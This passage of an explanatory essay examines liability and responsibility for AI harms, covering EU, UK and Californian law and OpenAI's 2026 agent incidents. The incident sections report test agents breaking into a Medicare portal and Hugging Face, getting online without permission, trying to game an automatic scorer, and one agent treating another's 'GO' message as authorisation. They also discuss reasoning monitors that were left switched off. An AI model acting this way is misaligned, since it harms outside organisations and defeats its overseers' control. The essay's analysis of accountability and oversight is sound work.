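- The court makes the same presumption if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
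- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it can't use its terms and conditions to avoid liability to an injured person, and it can't reduce what it owes because someone else was also at fault. In a case like *Benavides v. Tesla*, a carmaker with a defective car would owe the injured bystander full compensation and could only try to recover part of it from the driver.

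The directive still sets conditions on compensation. A cancer-detection program that misses one tumour in a thousand may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. If so, the patient whose tumour it missed gets nothing. The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. The executive whom Matthias's lift left waiting couldn't claim, because he lost money but suffered no injury. A job applicant rejected by biased software couldn't claim either, unless the rejection had damaged her health.

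Makers also have a defence that closely resembles Matthias's argument. A maker isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale or while the maker still controlled it. The maker's own ignorance isn't enough. Whether the defence succeeds may depend largely on how a court describes the defect. If the defect is "this dog gallops to save power", perhaps no test would have revealed it. If it is "this dog can learn to move at dangerous speeds near children", the designers could have discovered it by thinking about how the dog learns. The second description seems better, because the dog is unsafe without a speed limit, however it comes to move fast. Within limits, EU countries can also keep or introduce rules that remove this defence, so a victim might be compensated for an undiscoverable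 defect in one country but not in another.

### The directive that the EU dropped

The Product Liability Directive mainly covers manufacturers, importers and sellers. A patient whose doctor relied carelessly on an AI system might want to sue the hospital instead, but she would normally have to prove negligence under her country's law.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such cases easier. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022), the directive would have set common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof in fault-based claims. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

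So the patient will often find it easier to sue the company that made the system than the hospital that used it badly. That may get her compensated, but courts could then examine the software more often than whoever decided how doctors should use it. The experiments with radiologists suggest that those decisions matter a great deal.

### A duty to make oversight possible

To prevent harm, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

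This is more demanding than the policies Green criticised, under which an agency could comply by having someone sign each decision. It also puts the duty on the companies, so an overwhelmed reviewer could point out that her employer never gave her the training or authority she needed. But a rule can't make people good at monitoring, so a company might comply fully with Article 14 and still have reviewers who miss most mistakes.

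The Article doesn't give victims compensation. It could still help them, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product was defective.

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products such as medical devices.

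### Who made the decision?

A German woman, identified in court papers as OQ, applied for a bank loan. The bank refused after getting a low credit score for her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. Each could say that the other was responsible, SCHUFA because it had only calculated the score, and the bank because it had relied on a score it couldn't explain.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that this is a ban in principle, so it protects people even if they don't object. The ban doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law allows it. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it hadn't made any decision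 because the bank was free to lend to the applicant.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this rested on a finding that, in practice, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" where the score was too low.

The court was also worried about a gap in answerability. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ would have had no right to demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA. She could have asked the bank, but Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* notes that a bank generally doesn't have that information. By treating the score as a decision, the court gave her the right to ask SCHUFA, which could explain it.

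The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human who rarely disagrees with the machine. It is less useful in a case like the recruiters'. They often overruled the biased AI, so they may not have drawn "strongly" on its advice, even though that advice still changed whom they chose.

### "The AI did it"

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, including fees.

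California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts.

California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, may not change many cases. When the state's Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), it knew of no defendant who had used that defence successfully. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text avoids this by letting defendants argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it,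 or that someone else was at fault.

Foreseeability matters most for responsibility gaps, because Matthias argued that machines are unpredictable, not that they are to blame. AB 316 stops companies in California from shifting responsibility onto a machine, but they can still answer a negligence claim by arguing that they couldn't have predicted the harm. AB 316 therefore doesn't make anyone liable for a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

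### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who answers | Is fault necessary? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who owed the victim reasonable care | Yes | Compensation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, sometimes an importer or seller | No, but there must be a defect | Compensation for injury and for damage to private property or data |
| UK rule on insuring self-driving cars | The car's insurer | No | Compensation, which the insurer can try to recover from others |
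| UK Automated Vehicles Act, regulatory penalties | The self-driving entity or licensed operator | No | Fines, or loss of permission to operate |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, safety-information offences | The same companies, and some individuals | Mostly presumed, unless the accused proves proper care | Fines or prison |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | No, a breach of the rules is enough | Fines from regulators |
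| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes the automated decision, including some scoring agencies | No | Limits on such decisions, and a right to an explanation |
| California's AB 316 | Developers, modifiers and users of AI | Depends on the claim | The defendant loses one defence |
| Serious crimes in general | Individuals, sometimes companies | Yes, often intent or knowledge | Punishment |

### Does payment close the gap?

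The British insurance rule, which comes from a separate law passed in 2018, is the closest in the table to compensation without fault. If an insured self-driving car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims, who don't have to prove that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone at fault, such as the manufacturer.

This pays the victim without giving her anyone to blame, as Danaher said of insurance funds. But payment doesn't settle the moral question, because a company can compensate every victim in full and still plainly be to blame. Suppose the maker of the robot dogs discovers that a speed limit would prevent most injuries but make the dogs less popular. It calculates that compensating the injured children would cost less than the lost sales, so it leaves out the limit and pays every family in full.

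Conversely, a company that tested its dogs as carefully as anyone could might still lose in court, and the child's parents would be mistaken to treat the payment as an admission of wrongdoing.

Insurance may even make it harder to see who was at fault. Once the insurer has paid, the victim has less reason to sue, and the insurer and the manufacturer may settle the question of fault privately. Britain plans to have independent inspectors investigate some crashes, which should help victims find out what happened. But the Department for Transport wants them to establish causes without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. A bereaved family could therefore receive money and a thorough explanation and still not be told whether anyone had wronged them.

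Liability is more useful for preventing future responsibility gaps than for closing past ones. A maker that must pay for every injury has a reason to look for dangerous behaviour before its customers find it. If one of its robot dogs learns to gallop indoors and injures a child, the maker pays the hospital bill and now knows that its dogs can learn to do this. It can't then tell the parents of a second injured child that it couldn't have foreseen the behaviour.

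## Who answers when an AI agent acts beyond its instructions?

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computer systems belonging to an Australian government agency and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had told the agents to attack either organisation, so OpenAI might seem to have the same excuse as the lift maker in Matthias's example.

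### The Medicare portal

In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find information online about public spending on medicine, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. Early on 19 June it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

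Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the delays that followed, using emails and text messages that the government gave to Parliament in November. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

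OpenAI built the agent, set its task and ran it without the usual safeguards of its public models. As both developer and operator, it couldn't blame a customer for careless instructions. The agency might have protected its portal better, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why government systems hadn't detected the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). But any lapse in the government's security wouldn't excuse OpenAI.

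In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have informed the affected organisations much sooner. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

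These concessions are mostly about the delay. On the break-in itself, OpenAI apologised to Australians but said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". That rules out a deliberate attack by the company but leaves open whether it was careless.

Nobody has been charged. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and hadn't begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The main consequence so far is the government's plan to create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report such incidents, through legislation it expects to introduce in 2027. OpenAI may have owed the affected agency an explanation, but no law clearly required one. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and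 Anthropic both acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to tell the government.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. The test, called ExploitGym, requires agents to find and use weaknesses in software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it didn't apply all the safeguards it uses for released products.

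Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had no permission to create, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to get the answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's scorer never made the check they were trying to beat, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

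OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before the attack. The table below draws on OpenAI's account and on Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't learn how significant this was |
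| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents using the board to move through the network | Decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–8 July | An outage that heavy agent activity had caused in an internal service | Repaired the service, then restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, which led them to connect their agents to the attack | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

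Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked it whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI has since paused some training and changed its rules on alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to keep its documents. Fortune (2026) reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the worst.

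### "Could have" or "should have"?

In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI came much closer to admitting fault in the blog post than in the report, where it admitted only that people had a chance to act.

The second version is more accurate. OpenAI's staff didn't know that the agents would attack Hugging Face, just as a drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit. By 27 June, people at the company had seen agents get online without permission during tests, some of which rewarded agents for breaking into software. They could therefore foresee that an agent might break into somebody else's software.

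OpenAI also had better ways to control the agents. It used automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning as they work, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In another check, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when run with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software.

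OpenAI as a whole is a better target for blame than the staff on call on 27 June, because it separated the people who had seen the warnings from the people who could act on them. The staff on call may not have known what another team had seen in May. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test, and if the old rules left that unclear, singling out those employees would make them a moral crumple zone.

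The Medicare case is less clear. The agent needed the internet to do its task, and the warnings known by 19 June had come from other tests. Still, OpenAI was sending an agent with reduced safeguards to other people's websites, and took almost two months to find out what the agent had done there. The agent had failed to get into one institute's data before it tried Medicare. Somebody watching for such attempts might have stopped it in time.

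Outside investigators have examined only part of this. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI asked them to study 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June. They also concentrated on the agents' behaviour, but blame would depend more on what the staff knew.

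According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests. Responsibility is harder to assign if a developer hires another firm to run the test. Suppose the firm forgets to disconnect the test from the internet, and the developer never warned it that the model tries to get online. Both are to blame, the firm for leaving the connection open and the developer for not warning it, and neither is excused by the other's failure.

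### What do agents change?

Somebody who starts an AI agent makes one decision, after which the agent may make thousands that nobody has considered. This distinguishes it from an ordinary program, which can also run for days without supervision. Having the agent ask for permission each time doesn't help much, because users approve almost everything. Reviewing every step properly would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

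Agents can also influence one another. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent stopped after reasoning that the task didn't cover harming an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. If soldiers had done this, we would ask who gave the order, but here the order came from a program with no authority to give one. Some agents refused to take part, so testing one of them alone might not have revealed what the group would do.

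This gives OpenAI little excuse, because all the agents were running in its own tests. The problem is harder when agents belong to different companies. Suppose a shop's agent sends a badly worded message to a bank's agent, which treats it as an instruction and empties a customer's account. Each company had tested its own agent carefully, and neither agent had ever misbehaved alone. The bank is to blame if it could have trained its agent to ignore instructions from unknown senders. After the events of July, a bank could not easily claim that nobody had thought of this risk.

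Finally, many people will delegate to agents they don't understand. Imagine a student, not OpenAI, had asked a publicly available agent to research medical spending. She wouldn't have expected it to break into a government website. Because she wouldn't have understood what the agent could do, she would fail the first half of the tracing condition, and any blame would have to be traced to the developer. It would be different if she had switched off the agent's safeguards and told it to get the figures by any means.

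People can give each other short instructions because they share a great deal of background knowledge. A manager who asks an assistant for figures on health spending doesn't need to tell him not to break the law. She can also ask him whether he understands why a rule matters, and correct him if he doesn't. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that an AI agent hasn't learned an organisation's unwritten rules by working there, and that talking to it may not reliably change how it behaves.

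### Setting the rules in advance

Baum and colleagues therefore want people to exercise more of their control before an agent starts. They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's description of a supervisor's job, which is to plan the task, teach the machine, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the result. Monitoring and intervening at every step would defeat the purpose of an agent, so they propose "anticipatory oversight", which shifts the effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

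Their main example is a professor whose agent handles dozens of her emails an hour. Before it starts, she writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out rules, limits and values, and says when the agent must stop and ask her. She might forbid it to discuss unpublished results and require it to pass on anything from a journalist. Afterwards she reads its records and its reasons for what it did, and revises the agenda.

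In the terms of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, the agenda makes the agent respond to the professor's distant reasons, such as her commitment to confidentiality, as well as to her wish to get an email answered. It can also help to locate a failure. Suppose the agent sends a student's private medical information to a colleague. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, each of which could explain this:

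- **Specification:** she never wrote a rule about students' health.
- **Translation:** she wrote "keep personal matters private", but the software applied this only to messages with "private" in the subject line.
- **Compliance:** the agent had the right rule and broke it.
- **Inspection:** the records showed an earlier leak, but she didn't read them.

The first and last point towards the professor, and the other two mostly towards the developer.

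Baum and colleagues also argue that whoever sets the agenda is strictly answerable for what the agent does, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. As in Kiener's earlier work, strict answerability doesn't require fault, so the student may still have nobody to blame.

Strict answerability also depends on luck. Two professors might give their agents identical agendas, and only one of the agents might leak anything. Baum and colleagues discuss this problem and the risk that an agenda gives people an illusion of control. That risk is serious because someone who has written forty sensible rules may feel that she has the agent under control, even though she knows only what she asked it to do.

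The attack on Hugging Face shows that an agenda achieves little if agents don't follow it. OpenAI had decided that the agents should work separately and offline. Some noted in their reasoning that they were probably going beyond the task, but went ahead. More detailed rules probably wouldn't have prevented this failure of compliance. An alarm went off on 27 June, but the staff let the test continue. Anticipatory oversight still needs somebody who will stop the agent when an alarm sounds. Baum and colleagues recognise this and present anticipatory oversight as an addition to live monitoring.

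### Is full accountability impossible?

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that when AI agents are autonomous enough, no system that assigns responsibility to individuals can meet four minimal requirements. They imagine a group of agents that manages a hospital's ventilators and overrides the doctors' rules about who gets one, and a patient dies. The doctor didn't make the decision, and the developer couldn't have foreseen it.

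The four requirements, or axioms, are:

- **Attributability:** an individual is responsible only if they helped to cause the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's responsibility exceeds their ability to predict the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** for every type of outcome, at least one individual has more than a trivial share of responsibility.
- **Completeness:** the shares of responsibility for every type of outcome add up to the whole.

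The theorem applies when humans and AI agents influence one another in a loop. It defines each agent's autonomy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If the smallest loop has $n$ members, the axioms conflict once every agent's autonomy exceeds $1 - 1/n$.

A simplified argument shows where this threshold comes from. Suppose that when the agents have autonomy $A$, nobody in the loop can predict more than a fraction $1 - A$ of what happens. By the foreseeability bound, each member's share of responsibility is then at most $1 - A$, so the shares of all $n$ members add up to at most $n(1 - A)$. If $A$ is greater than $1 - 1/n$, this total is less than 1, which violates completeness.

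For example, a doctor and three AI agents form a loop of four, so the threshold is 0.75. If the agents' autonomy is 0.8, each member can have at most 20% of the responsibility. Together they can have at most 80%, so at least 20% belongs to nobody.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their result holds only within their model. Their simulations of 3,000 invented groups agreed with the theorem, which is a useful check on the mathematics but can't show that real hospitals or companies fit the model.

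Even if the proof is sound, we don't have to accept all four axioms. Completeness is implausible for blame, because it rules out accidents that are nobody's fault. It is more plausible for compensation, since somebody has to bear the whole cost of an injury. But the foreseeability bound is implausible for compensation, because strict liability makes people pay for harms they couldn't predict. The axioms conflict only if we accept them all for the same kind of responsibility, and neither blame nor compensation seems to require all four.

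If the foreseeability bound concerns what people can actually predict, it also has the odd consequence of rewarding carelessness. A company that never tests its agents can predict less than one that tests them thoroughly, so the bound would cap its responsibility at a lower level. The bound is much more reasonable if it concerns what people could have predicted with proper care, but we can't determine that by measuring how independent an agent's beliefs are.

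Another assumption is that responsibility comes in shares that add up to a fixed total. But if two people push a man off a bridge together, each seems fully to blame for his death. Courts can similarly hold each of several defendants liable for compensating the whole loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this legal rule as a model for highly autonomous systems, so their conclusion is less bleak than the word "impossibility" suggests. They think groups will have to share accountability where individuals can't carry it alone.

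They also claim that more oversight or transparency can't solve the problem while the agents' autonomy stays the same. But people choose how much autonomy to give an agent. If a hospital lets its agents override doctors so often that nobody can answer for the results, it should first ask whether it was right to give them that much autonomy.

### Could the agent itself be liable?

Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that a prosecution would be difficult because hacking offences usually require intent or knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality, so in law it can't have either. Prosecutors would have to prove intent or knowledge on the part of the company or person who deployed it, which is very hard if nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did.

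One proposal is to give AI systems a limited form of legal personhood. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property, make contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. An agent with this status could hold insurance or its own fund, so a victim could claim against it without working out which of the companies behind it made the mistake.

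The money would still come from people, so compulsory insurance for developers could achieve the same result without making the agent a person. Personhood might even leave victims worse off, because a developer could put a small sum into each agent's fund and argue that the agent, not the developer, owes the rest. Air Canada tried a crude version of this argument when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity.

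It is also unclear whether the legal person would be each copy of a model or the model itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one research model, each working on its own task, and some of them refused to take part. If each copy is a person, the victim has to sue about 700 defendants that may no longer be running. Treating the model as the person would make it liable for what some copies did even though others refused to do it.

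Legal personhood wouldn't provide anyone to blame, either. A court could fine an agent or order its deletion, but Sparrow's objection to punishing machines would still apply. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI's officers should be held accountable. Convicting the agent could make it easier for them to avoid accountability.

The Australian government's review suggested a different way to deal with the problem of intent, a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit a crime if it developed a model that behaved harmfully and hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the AI or anyone at the company intended the harm. In a case like the Medicare breach, they would have to show that watching the agent more closely was a reasonable precaution. The government has agreed to consider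 changes to the criminal law, but it hasn't yet committed to this offence.
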